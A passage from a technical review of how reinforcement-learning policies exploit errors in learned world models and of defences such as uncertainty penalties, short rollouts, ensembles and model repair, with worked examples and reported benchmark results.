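The most serious limitation of these four studies is that none reports a ranking test on policies optimised against the world model under test. More trials and more policies of the same kind would not remove it. A model can rank eight existing policies perfectly and still be exploitable, because it only has to order those eight correctly. If its error in estimating each policy's value is at most B, it will correctly order any two whose true values differ by more than 2B.

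Existing policies are also easy cases for a world model. Choromanski and colleagues chose their ordinary scenes to resemble the data that had trained both the policies and the video model. A policy trained on human demonstrations tends to move the robot as people did, and the model has the most data on those movements. Optimising a policy against the model does not keep it close to that data. A policy trained on demonstrations misses a grasp by accident, but if a model wrongly predicts success for a near miss, a policy trained inside it earns the same reward for the miss as for a firm grip. That policy may come to miss more often without any fall in its predicted success rate.

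Ha and Schmidhuber trained five Doom policies inside a learned model. The policies' scores in the model and in the real game had a Spearman rank correlation of −0.7, so policies that scored higher in the model tended to score lower in the real game. This isn't a test of one fixed model, though, because each policy was scored in the model at a different level of randomness.

Researchers could test for exploitation directly by saving copies of a policy at intervals while it trains inside the world model, then running every copy on the real robot. If the success rate kept rising in the model but not on the robot, they would know roughly when exploitation began. They would have to repeat the test for each new training run, because the policy may exploit a different error each time.

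## Keeping plans where the model is reliable

A learned model is usually more accurate near its training data than far from it. Several defences are therefore meant to keep the planner away from the model's errors rather than correct them. They shorten the model's rollouts, lower the reward for uncertain steps, or plan for the worst environment consistent with the data.

### Short rollouts from real states

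MBPO starts each rollout from a recorded state and stops it after a few steps. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) explains that the recorded states also determine where the model is accurate, so each rollout starts where the model has data. Stopping early limits how much error can build up.

Rewards beyond the end of the rollout still count. MBPO trains a value function Q(s, a), a network that estimates how much discounted reward the policy will earn after taking action a in state s. Updates along a k-step rollout move Q(s₀, a₀) towards

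r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏQ(sₖ, aₖ)

The last term is itself an estimate from the network, and using one estimate to train another is called "bootstrapping". It allows a discount factor of 0.99 even though the model only has to be accurate for a few steps. Dropping the last term changes the problem, and can change which policy is best. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a task in which a policy that takes quick rewards is best over the first H steps but not over the full H + 3.

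Janner and colleagues first derived a worst-case guarantee, which implied that real data are always preferable to model rollouts. They could justify short rollouts only after adding a measurement of how well the model generalises. In their experiments, their algorithm, MBPO, matched the final performance of the best model-free methods and worked on long tasks where other model-based methods failed entirely.

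### Disagreement within an ensemble

A model may be reliable for 100 steps from one state and for none from another, so a fixed rollout length can be too short for some states and too long for others. Most methods for telling such states apart train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same dynamics from different random starting weights and often from different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge elsewhere.

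Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe the usual design. Each network predicts a bell curve for the next state. The width of the curves represents randomness in the environment, which more data cannot remove. The differences between the networks' predictions represent epistemic uncertainty. A common measure is the standard deviation of the centres μ₁, …, μ_N:

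u(s, a) = std(μ₁(s, a), …, μ_N(s, a))

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) measured an ensemble's uncertainty on a slot machine with two arms, using a dataset that contained no pulls of the second arm. The uncertainty was about ten times larger for the second arm than for the first.

An ensemble can also make exploits less rewarding without any measure of disagreement, but this depends on how often a new model is chosen. Suppose one of five models is missing the wall in the maze. If each rollout uses a single model chosen at random, the wall route works a fifth of the time and is worth 0.2 × 0.729 = 0.146, compared with 0.478 for the corridors. MBPO-style methods instead choose a model at random for every step. An agent that keeps pushing against the wall then gets through as soon as the faulty model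 is chosen, so the wall route is worth 0.52 and still ranks first. Ni and colleagues keep one model for the whole rollout.

### A reward penalty for uncertainty

In offline learning no new data will correct the model, so Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, made uncertain steps less attractive. Their method trains the policy in the learned model with the reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

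where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The right λ follows from the exact version of the simulation lemma. Let V be the true value of a policy π from each state, and let G(s, a) be the average of V over the model's next states minus its average over the real ones. Then

J_model(π) − J_true(π) = γ E[Σₜ γᵗG(sₜ, aₜ)]

with the average taken over rollouts in the model. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, V lies between 0 and the effective horizon h, so G is at most h times the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions. Suppose that u is at least as large as that distance for every state and action. With λ = γh, the penalty then removes at least as much value as the model's errors could have added, so the penalised value is a lower bound on the true value.

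In the maze, no policy can earn more than 1, so λ = 0.9 × 1 is enough. If u is 1 for the push against the missing wall and 0 everywhere else, and the wall is one step from the start, the push has a discounted visit count of 0.9 and the penalty is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The wall route's value falls from 0.729 to −0.081, just below its true value of 0. The corridors keep their value of 0.478, so the planner takes them.

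### What the lower bound protects

The lower bound holds for every policy, including the policy π̂ that the planner chooses. Let ε_u(π) be the discounted sum of u along π's rollouts in the model. For any other policy π,

J_true(π̂) ≥ J_pen(π̂) ≥ J_pen(π) ≥ J_true(π) − 2λε_u(π)

The first step applies the lower bound, and the second holds because π̂ has the highest penalised value. In the third, the model may underestimate π's return by up to λε_u(π), and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. The policy that collected the data mostly visits familiar states, so its ε_u should be small. The chosen policy should therefore be at least nearly as good as the data-collecting policy.

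This guarantee doesn't require a correct ranking. Suppose three policies have these values:

| Policy | True value | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 10 | 3 |
| Familiar | 5 | 4.5 |
| Cautious | 4 | 3.8 |

The planner chooses the familiar policy and earns at least its penalised value of 4.5. But the unfamiliar policy is worth twice as much as the familiar one, so the penalised values rank the two in the wrong order. Some reversals like this must exist, by the theorem that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable. If the penalty is large enough, they can make the planner miss a good policy but not accept one that earns less than its penalised value.

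However, the guarantee requires a large penalty. At γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so if the model may misplace 1% of the probability on a step, the penalty for that step is 0.99, almost the highest possible reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise concludes that a provably sufficient penalty for steps outside the data is on the order of the highest possible value.

Yu and colleagues therefore tuned λ. They set u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted, and acknowledged that this estimate has no guarantee. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, methods of this type now typically use disagreement within the ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies such a penalty to real robots.

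Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that random actions get 0 and an expert gets 100. MOPO scored higher than plain MBPO on 11 of 12 datasets, in one case by 63.3 to 9.7. On the twelfth, from the one-legged Hopper robot, MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0, while a policy that simply imitated the data scored 111.9. In theory MOPO should have come close to the policy behind the data, so either the uncertainty estimate or the training fell short.

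The penalty still allowed the agent to go beyond its data. MOPO trained on recordings of a simulated cheetah running and learned to jump while running. Its return was 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and the 1,809 that the best recorded episode would have earned under the same reward.

### Absorbing states and worst-case planning

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year as MOPO, uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. For each state and action, it finds the two networks in the ensemble whose predictions are furthest apart:

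disagreement(s, a) = maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖μᵢ(s, a) − μⱼ(s, a)‖

If the disagreement exceeds the threshold, the modified model sends the agent to an absorbing state, a low-reward state it can't leave. Otherwise, the modified model follows the learned model. Kearns and Singh used almost the same construction, but with visit counts instead of disagreement. If the learned model is exact wherever disagreement is within the threshold, and the absorbing state's reward is no higher than the lowest real reward, the modified model never overestimates a policy's value.

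Yu and colleagues note that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9, and only its third action is uncertain, with an uncertainty of 0.05. With λ = 9, the penalty lowers the policy's value from 10 to 9.6. If the same action crosses MOReL's threshold and the absorbing state gives no reward, the agent receives only the first three rewards, and the policy's value is 2.7.

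Worst-case planning works with a set M of transition models that are all compatible with the data. It picks the policy with the best worst case:

max_π min_{m∈M} J_m(π)

Researchers call this a robust MDP. If the set contains the true dynamics, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true value, as with MOPO. Suppose three models fit the data equally well. A shortcut is worth 10, 9 or 0 depending on the model, and the main road is worth 5 in all three. The worst-case planner takes the main road, although the shortcut averages 6.3.

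The calculation is manageable when the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. If the true next-state distribution may differ from the model's by a total variation distance of u, the worst case moves a share u of the probability from the best next states to the worst. This lowers the expected value of the next state by at most u × h, so MOPO's theoretical penalty is at least as pessimistic as this kind of robust planning.

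Choosing the worst case separately for each state can combine errors that could never occur together. If a robot's floor is either slippery everywhere or nowhere, a planner should not have to assume that it is slippery only where that would do the most harm. Sets of models that exclude such impossible combinations are less pessimistic but much harder to use. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that for general sets, even finding one policy's worst-case value is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all cases.

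### Collapse under the true dynamics

If model errors were the main problem in offline learning, a perfect model should solve it. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and keeping the rest of the algorithm. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties of MOPO, MOReL and a later method, MOBILE, all become zero. The three methods then reduce to the same procedure, so one set of results covers them all. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL as a remedy.

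| D4RL dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
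| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The score fell below 20 on five of the nine datasets. It mostly held up on HalfCheetah, but model errors can't explain any of the declines.

Sims and colleagues traced the problem to short rollouts. Suppose every recorded episode stays at position 0 of a long corridor, each action moves the agent at most one position forward, and rollouts last three steps. The agent can act at positions 0, 1 and 2, so the algorithm trains the values there. The agent can reach position 3 only at the end of a rollout, when it can no longer act. The algorithm uses the value at position 3 as a target when training the value at position 2, but never trains the value at position 3 itself. Sims and colleagues call such states "edge-of-reach", meaning that some policy can reach them at the final step of a rollout but no policy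 can reach them earlier.

An error of ε at an edge-of-reach state adds an error of γᵏ⁻ᵗε at step t of a k-step rollout, so with γ = 0.99, 97% of the error reaches the start of a three-step rollout. Training also favours overestimates, because the policy moves towards whatever has the highest estimated value. These overestimates can then compound, because one network computes all the values and raising the estimate at position 2 tends to raise it at position 3 too. If the estimate at position 3 is always 2% higher than at position 2, then, ignoring rewards, each update multiplies the value at position 2 by 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, which makes it 100 million times larger after about 1,900 updates.

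Even with a learned model, the estimated values in the experiments passed 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step, but the rewards the agent collected in the model stayed below 10. They were also no higher than the true rewards. On one Walker2d dataset, for example, both were 3.96. If the agent had been exploiting errors in the model, the model's rewards would be expected to exceed the true ones.

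Sims and colleagues then built a small test in which a point moves around a plane, with exact dynamics and 10-step rollouts in a 30-step task. The policy improved at first, then moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. Training succeeded when the researchers inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states, a change that affected only 0.4% of the states visited.

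RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, doesn't need the correct values. It trains N value functions and uses the lowest estimate in every target:

Qⁿ(s, a) ← r + γ minᵢ Qⁱ(s′, π(s′))

Taking the minimum lowers the estimates mainly at edge-of-reach states, because the value functions differ there but agree at states they were trained on. With a learned model, RAVL averaged 77 over 12 datasets, compared with 80 for MOBILE.

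In the collapse, the learned value function reverses the ranking of policies. This is not model exploitation in the formal sense, because a perfect model can't reverse the ranking of any two policies. Sims and colleagues argue that the older penalties worked largely by accident, because uncertain states are often also edge-of-reach states. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the collapse. On three datasets, MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's value functions correlated at only 0.27 to 0.49. Sims and colleagues also note that models for the main benchmarks are highly accurate, which leaves little to exploit, and that RAVL can be combined with an uncertainty penalty when models are less accurate. When they combined the two in tests on camera images, keeping the penalty improved performance.

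### Long rollouts without a penalty

Ni and colleagues addressed the same problem by making the rollouts longer instead. After a rollout of k steps, the bootstrapped term in the target has a weight of γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512, so an error in the value function has little effect on the target in a long rollout. The target then depends more on the rewards the model predicts, and so on the model's compounding errors. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same trade-off and uses a model that predicts the outcome of several actions at once, so that a long rollout needs fewer predictions.

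NEUBAY, a method by Ni and colleagues, controls the model's errors in two ways. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. In a test without it, the predicted states diverged after about 10 steps. NEUBAY also ends a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level in the dataset. In most tasks, the longest quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

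With stricter stopping rules, the average score on the D4RL running tasks fell from 80.1 to as low as 22.5. In the failed runs the value estimates were far too high, which supports the diagnosis of Sims and colleagues. NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to decide where to stop, but it doesn't lower the reward before that point.

NEUBAY treats the ensemble as a sample of possible environments and maximises the average return across them, rather than planning for the worst case. It uses a policy whose actions depend on what has happened so far in the episode. On the two-armed slot machine, the known arm pays out half the time. A policy with a large enough penalty always chooses that arm, however good the unknown arm is. NEUBAY's policy tries the unknown arm briefly and then settles on the better one, risking a small loss if the unknown arm is worse for a large gain if it is better.

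The main drawback of pessimism is that the agent passes up anything good that its data don't cover. Whether pessimism is still worthwhile depends on the data. NEUBAY, which does not use pessimism, was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies, but on only 3 of 15 that covered a narrow range of reasonably good behaviour. It averaged 80.1 on the D4RL running tasks, against 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. On a set of mazes it averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best of the other model-based methods. Adding a small penalty made no difference to its average on the running tasks and a large one lowered it to 57.4, but on one Hopper dataset a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues tuned their settings in the true environment, as is common in this field, but a team with only a fixed dataset could not do this.

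### Stopping rules on a real robot

Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that where an agent uses its model matters as much as how far ahead it looks. They express exploitation as a limit, C, on how much the model overrates a policy. C depends on the rollout length and the largest model error in the region the agent uses. This region contains the states and actions whose epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold κ₁, and rollouts stop when they leave it.

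Small errors can also add up inside this region, so Infoprop has a second stopping rule. It estimates how much information about the real environment each prediction loses and ends the rollout when the total exceeds the threshold κ₂. If each step loses 0.1 units and κ₂ is 2, the rollout ends after 20 steps, even though no single step lost much information.

Infoprop also changes how the ensemble generates a rollout. It treats the networks' predictions as noisy measurements of the same quantity and combines them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If a randomly chosen network made each prediction instead, disagreement between the networks would make the simulated environment noisier than the real one.

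With this method, a one-wheeled robot called the Mini Wheelbot learned to race from 11 minutes of real-world data and clearly outperformed a conventional controller. The robot kept collecting data as its policy improved, so the region where the model was reliable could grow.

### Filtering and weighting imagined rollouts

At the AAAI conference in 2026, Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, presented a filter for DreamerV3, a predecessor of the Minecraft agent Dreamer 4. Five small networks predict the next observation in compressed form, and the variance of their predictions measures uncertainty. The filter flags step t if

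u > μₜ + 2σₜ

where μₜ and σₜ are the running average and standard deviation of the uncertainty at that depth of the rollout. It discards a rollout if at least a quarter of its steps have flags. A separate threshold for each depth makes sense because uncertainty normally rises along a rollout, and it worked better than a single threshold.

In a driving simulator, the average reward rose from 375 with DreamerV3 to 476, and on six robot control tasks the average score rose from 457 to 608. Part of the gain came from a bonus that sent the agent to uncertain places in the real environment to collect data, although the filter also helped on its own in the driving test. The thresholds are relative to the model's recent rollouts, so if most rollouts drift into unreliable regions together, the thresholds rise and the filter discards only the worst.

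Robot policies that turn images and instructions into movements often train inside video models, where an error can look like a successful grasp. In September 2026, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, reduced the reward for such sequences:

R̂ = (1 − αH)R

R is the reward from a separate model that scores task success, H is a hallucination score from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the reduction. A network predicts H from the generated images and the robot's actions. It was trained on comparisons between generated and real videos of the same movements.

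On 50 short videos with human labels, the hallucination score ranked a faulty video above a sound one 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality ranked the two correctly only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp picture does not indicate a correct prediction.

On three groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, the average success rate was 48.7% before training in the world model, 60.9% after ordinary training and 63.7% with the hallucination score. With α = 0.3, the score helped on two groups but lowered success on the third from 64.0% to 61.6%. A stronger setting, α = 1, raised it to 66.2%. On a real G1 humanoid robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and the original policy in 27. WoVR, an earlier method that starts some rollouts from keyframes, succeeded in 29. The three-trial difference between HaWMPO and WoVR could easily be due to chance.

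Unlike MOPO's penalty, the formula gives no lower bound on real return. With α = 0.3, a completely hallucinated success still scores 0.7, so a policy that always hallucinates success would rank above one that really succeeds 60% of the time.

*WISE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the world model only at moments that matter for the task, such as when the robot is about to touch an object. Starting from the real state at each of these moments, the model predicts the outcomes of several candidate movements over a short horizon. On three simulated tasks, this method had a success rate of 68.3%, compared with 60.4% when the model ran from all states, and it used about 80% fewer starting states. Using the same number of randomly chosen states gave 59.1%, so the choice of states mattered more than the reduction in their number.

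WISE also generates every outcome twice and discards a group of candidates if the two rankings differ too much. This removes rankings that depend on chance in the video model, but it can't detect an error the model repeats every time.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

Every method that relies on disagreement can miss errors, because networks with similar designs and the same training data can make the same mistake. In the earlier refugee example, two models trained on separate data agreed on a wrong prediction, so a penalty for disagreement would have been close to zero. Psenka and colleagues' planner found misleading inputs right next to ordinary states, where an ensemble would probably agree. Uncertainty estimates can also be too high, as when MOPO penalises a familiar action just because its outcome varies, since its measure includes the predicted randomness of the environment.

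Underestimates of uncertainty are more dangerous, because optimization steers the policy toward them. Suppose a model contains 1,000 false shortcuts, each with a higher predicted return than any real route, and the uncertainty estimate catches 99% of them. A policy chosen at random would rarely use one of the remaining ten, but a thorough planner will pick one. Raising the penalty coefficient doesn't help, because it multiplies an uncertainty that the ensemble has put near zero.

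## Correcting the model where policies exploit it

Other defences correct the model's errors instead of keeping the planner away from them. No dataset is large enough to make a model accurate everywhere, so the corrections have to target the states that optimised policies reach and the actions they take there.

### Data from the policy itself

Control engineers have long alternated between testing a controller on the real system and refitting their model with the new data. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) turned this practice into an algorithm with a guarantee. They first analyzed what can be guaranteed when the model is fit to a fixed dataset.

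Let ε be the model's average error on the dataset, measured as the L1 distance between the true and predicted next-state distributions. For each state and action, compare the share of discounted time that a policy π spends there in the real environment with the share of the data collected there. Let c(π) be the largest ratio between the two. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, and π̂ is the best policy in the model, then for any other policy π,

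J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ ½ (c(π̂) + c(π)) × γε/(1−γ)²

where J is the true value. Nobody knows π̂ before planning, so c(π̂) can turn out to be very large.

In the maze with the missing wall, suppose the wall is one step from the start and 0.1% of the data comes from pushing against it. If the model gets these pushes completely wrong (an L1 distance of 2) and everything else right, ε is 0.002. But the policy that heads for the wall spends 90% of its discounted time pushing against it, 900 times the share in the data. At γ = 0.9 the bound is then at least 81, although no policy can earn more than 10. Ratios this large are likely because planning steers policies towards regions with little data.

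The algorithm collects data in rounds. Half of each round's data comes from a fixed exploration source, such as an expert's demonstrations, and half from running the current policy. The model then trains on all the data so far, and the planner computes a new policy. In the maze, 45% of the next round's data would be pushes against the wall. A model that still predicted that the agent would pass through the wall would have an average error of 0.9 on that round's data, so the mistake would no longer be negligible in training.

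For the best policy π̂ from any round, the bound becomes

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ c(π) × γε̄/(1−γ)²

where ε̄ averages the error of each round's model on the data that its own policy helped to collect. The term c(π̂) is gone. Ross and Bagnell also require a "no-regret" training method, meaning that over many rounds its average error comes close to that of the best single model for all the data. Either the algorithm then finds a good policy, or no available model fits all the data well. With a fixed dataset, the model can fit well and the policy can still fail.

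The remaining factor, c(π), is why the exploration source has to supply half of the data in every round. The algorithm can only compete with policies whose states and actions that source covers. In tests on a simulated helicopter, an earlier method that used expert demonstrations only in the first round improved at first and then levelled off. When learning to hover, the new algorithm did well with each of three exploration sources, while training on a fixed dataset did well with only one of them in each version of the task.

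### Training on worst-case inputs

Agrawal and colleagues found that retraining on the planner's own plans did not narrow the gap between a plan's result in the model and its result in the simulator, but adversarial training did. Their adversarial method, which they call adversarial world modelling, alters the recorded data instead of collecting more.

Their model f takes an image in compressed form, z, and an action a, and predicts the next compressed image z′. For each recorded step, the method looks for small changes to z and a that make the prediction as wrong as possible:

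max ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²

Every entry of δ_z and δ_a must stay within a set limit. The method starts from random changes and uses the gradient to determine whether raising or lowering each entry increases the error. It takes one step in that direction and clips any entry that exceeds the limit. The model then trains to predict the original z′ from the altered inputs. This takes two gradient calculations per example instead of one. Using two or three steps brought no consistent benefit.

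Training the model on worst-case inputs helps a planner that follows the model's gradient. For example, suppose the next position equals the action a, but the model predicts a + 0.1 sin(100a). The error never exceeds 0.1, so it hardly affects a planner that compares widely spaced actions. But the slope of the prediction is 1 + 10 cos(100a), which ranges from −9 to 11, while the true slope is always 1. A planner that follows the slope gets stuck in the nearest ripple. Worst-case inputs expose the ripples because a tiny change in the action changes the prediction a lot, and training on those inputs flattens the ripples.

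The altered examples are slightly false, since a different action usually leads to a different state. If the changes are too large, the model stops making important distinctions. In one navigation task, success could drop significantly once the limit on δ_z reached half the standard deviation of the data.

To see the effect on planning, Agrawal and colleagues plotted the planning objective over a grid of plans for Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Adversarial training made the surface smoother, with fewer false optima and a wider basin around the correct plan. Retraining on the planner's own plans had almost no effect on its shape. Success rates over 50 trials per task also rose:

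| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Gradient planner, adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | 76% | 66% |

The gradient planner took about a tenth as long as the cross-entropy method. It succeeded in only three more trials than that method on PointMaze, but adversarial training added 17 successes on Reacher.

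The success rates and the narrower gap describe only the plans the planner chose. They show that the planner encountered fewer harmful errors, but the study did not test whether the model ranks other plans correctly.

### Refreshing a video model during training

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the data-collection loop to robot policies that act on camera images. They first train a video model on 1,500 recorded attempts by the starting policy. They then improve the policy by reinforcement learning inside the model, where a small network detects task success from the generated images. The improved policy makes 1,000 new attempts in the environment, and they train the model on these attempts before continuing to train the policy in the updated model.

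WoVR also limits how far errors can build up. The video model always receives the first image of the episode along with the most recent ones, which keeps the scene from drifting. Some rollouts start from a keyframe, a recorded moment shortly before the policy tends to fail. The model then doesn't have to predict the whole approach to an object before the grasp.

On the simulated LIBERO tasks, a policy trained on one demonstration per task succeeded 40.5% of the time on average. WMPO, an earlier method that trains the policy inside a video model without refreshing the model, raised this to 50.9%, and WoVR raised it to 69.5%. Reinforcement learning directly in the environment reached 44.6% with the same budget of 2,500 attempts per group of tasks. On the group with the longest tasks, WMPO did not improve on the initial 13.8%, while WoVR reached 35.8%.

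WoVR differs from WMPO in several ways, so these averages don't isolate the effect of the refresh. Jiang and colleagues tested the parts separately on two of the four groups:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% |
| No refresh, 1,500 attempts by the starting policy | 75.8% |
| No refresh, 2,500 attempts by the starting policy | 77.5% |
| Refresh, but no keyframes | 79.7% |
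| Full method | 82.5% |

Another 1,000 attempts by the starting policy added 1.7 points, while 1,000 by the improved policy added 6.7. This supports Ross and Bagnell's argument that more data of the same kind can't replace data from the policy being optimised. But most of the improvement over the starting policy came without any refresh.

Jiang and colleagues also tracked the policy's success in the model and in LIBERO during training. Before the refresh, success in the model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged. Afterwards the two agreed more closely. This comes close to a direct test for exploitation, but a lag does not prove a reversal, where a later version of the policy does better than an earlier one in the model but worse in LIBERO.

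On real robots, WoVR raised average success from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a cheaper, less precise Piper arm, with 90 trials per arm. WMPO reached 64.5% and 18.9%. However, WoVR did not refresh the model in these experiments, because collecting the extra data would have taken too long. Its model learned from attempts by several versions of the policy saved during initial training. The real-robot results are therefore evidence for the rest of the method, but not for correcting the model during optimisation.

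### Learning from failed attempts

The first model can already be so useful partly because its training data include failures. *World-Env* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) kept its world model fixed throughout policy training but varied the data the model had learned from. When the data contained only successful demonstrations, policies trained in the model averaged 65.9% on LIBERO, compared with 74.9% for the policy they started from, so the training seems to have made that policy worse. Adding attempts by an imitation policy with random noise in its actions, many of which failed, raised the average to 79.6%.

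Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, counted how often such data correct a wrong outcome. They replayed recorded movements from 50 short clips in which a real robot handled an object, and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones:

| Training data for the model | Failures predicted as successes | Successes predicted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 11 of 20 | 2 of 30 |
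| Demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | 1 of 20 | 4 of 30 |

If these error rates were the same for every policy, a real difference of 10 points between two policies would appear as about 4 points in the first model and 8 in the second. The second model would make policies easier to rank. But Guo and colleagues did not compare rankings, and the replayed clips don't show how accurate the model would be for a policy optimised against it.

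Guo and colleagues ran two rounds of the full loop on five tasks, including scooping peanuts and wiping a whiteboard. In each round the robot made 50 real attempts per task, and the updated model generated 500 more. The policy then learned to imitate the successful attempts, both real and generated. Its success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points, and the generated attempts accounted for 11.6 of them.

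*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a video model with a conventional physics simulator for training robot policies. On a real robot, a policy trained in the video model put an eggplant into a sink in 72% of trials, compared with 32% for one trained in the simulator and 4% for one that only imitated demonstrations. The video model also did better on two other tasks, but the simulator did better at closing a drawer, by 74% to 62%. In these experiments, as in WoVR's on real robots, the researchers had not updated the model with data from the improved policy.

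Sharma and colleagues then trained the model on about 100 real attempts at each of the four tasks. After further training in the updated model, the policy closed the drawer 95% of the time. But in another experiment the policy had reached 100% without an update to the model, by training on the starting image of that task, so the update may have contributed little to the 95%. Sharma and colleagues warn that policies trained in video models may exploit hallucinated physics and need safety checks before use.

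### Human judgements of realism

Collecting data from the policy may be too dangerous, or the developers may no longer have access to the environment. For such cases, Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose RENEW, in which people compare two rollouts from the model and pick the more realistic one. People can spot errors, such as an object passing through a wall, even in tasks they could not demonstrate themselves.

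The choices train the transition model T̂ directly. The log-likelihood of a rollout σ under the model is

ℓ(σ) = Σₜ log T̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

and the model's probability that a person prefers σ to σ′ is

P(σ ≻ σ′) = 1 / (1 + e^(ℓ(σ′) − ℓ(σ)))

For each comparison, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability of the person's choice. In the experiments each rollout was a single step, so P simplifies to p/(p + p′), where p is the model's probability for the chosen step and p′ is its probability for the other. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance that a push takes the agent through the wall and a 10% chance that it leaves the agent in place. If the person picks staying in place, P = 0.1 and the loss is 2.3. If training raises the probability of staying in place to 90%, the loss falls to 0.1.

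With this loss, repeated comparisons can make the model too optimistic when outcomes are random. If a machine works 70% of the time and people always pick the more plausible outcome, the loss keeps falling as the model's probability of success approaches 100%.

RENEW focuses its queries on uncertain parts of the model. It trains an ensemble of three networks and samples starting states with probability proportional to the networks' disagreement, which it recalculates after each round of labels. If all three networks fail to predict the same wall, they agree with each other there, so RENEW will seldom query it.

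The researchers first trained maze models on 500 transitions per network, then gave them 1,600 preference labels. The table shows the percentage of transitions that the models predicted correctly:

| Maze size | Before repair | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

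The labels came from a program rather than people. The program had access to the true next state and always chose the closer prediction, whereas human labels would contain mistakes. Preferences are also an inefficient way to learn dynamics from scratch, since a model trained this way needed about a million labels to become roughly as accurate as one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW is more practical for repairing a model that is already mostly right.

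Choosing questions by uncertainty did not always help. In one comparison on the Acrobot pendulum task, the error was 15.1 with random questions and 18.6 with questions chosen by uncertainty. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that disagreement is a less reliable guide to error when states are continuous.

The experiments measured prediction error and uncertainty, but did not train policies in the repaired models or check whether any two policies were still ranked in the wrong order. At 94.9% accuracy, 51 of every 1,000 transitions are still wrong, and a single wrong transition can reverse a ranking.

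### Whether repeated repair converges

In a simple case, the loop of planning and retraining has to end. Suppose the environment is deterministic, the rewards are known, and the model stores every transition the agent has tried. If a plan earns less than the model predicted, at least one predicted transition must have been wrong. The agent records the true transition, and the model predicts it correctly from then on. An environment with 400 cells and 4 moves per cell has 1,600 transitions, so at most 1,600 plans can fail in this way.

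The final model can still be exploitable. Suppose the maze has a real shortcut worth 0.729, but the model wrongly includes a wall that blocks it. The agent takes the corridors and earns 0.478, exactly as predicted. No recorded step contradicts the model, so the loop stops with the shortcut still ranked below the corridors. Correcting this underestimate requires data from another source that covers the shortcut, which the exploration half of Ross and Bagnell's algorithm can provide if it reaches that part of the maze.

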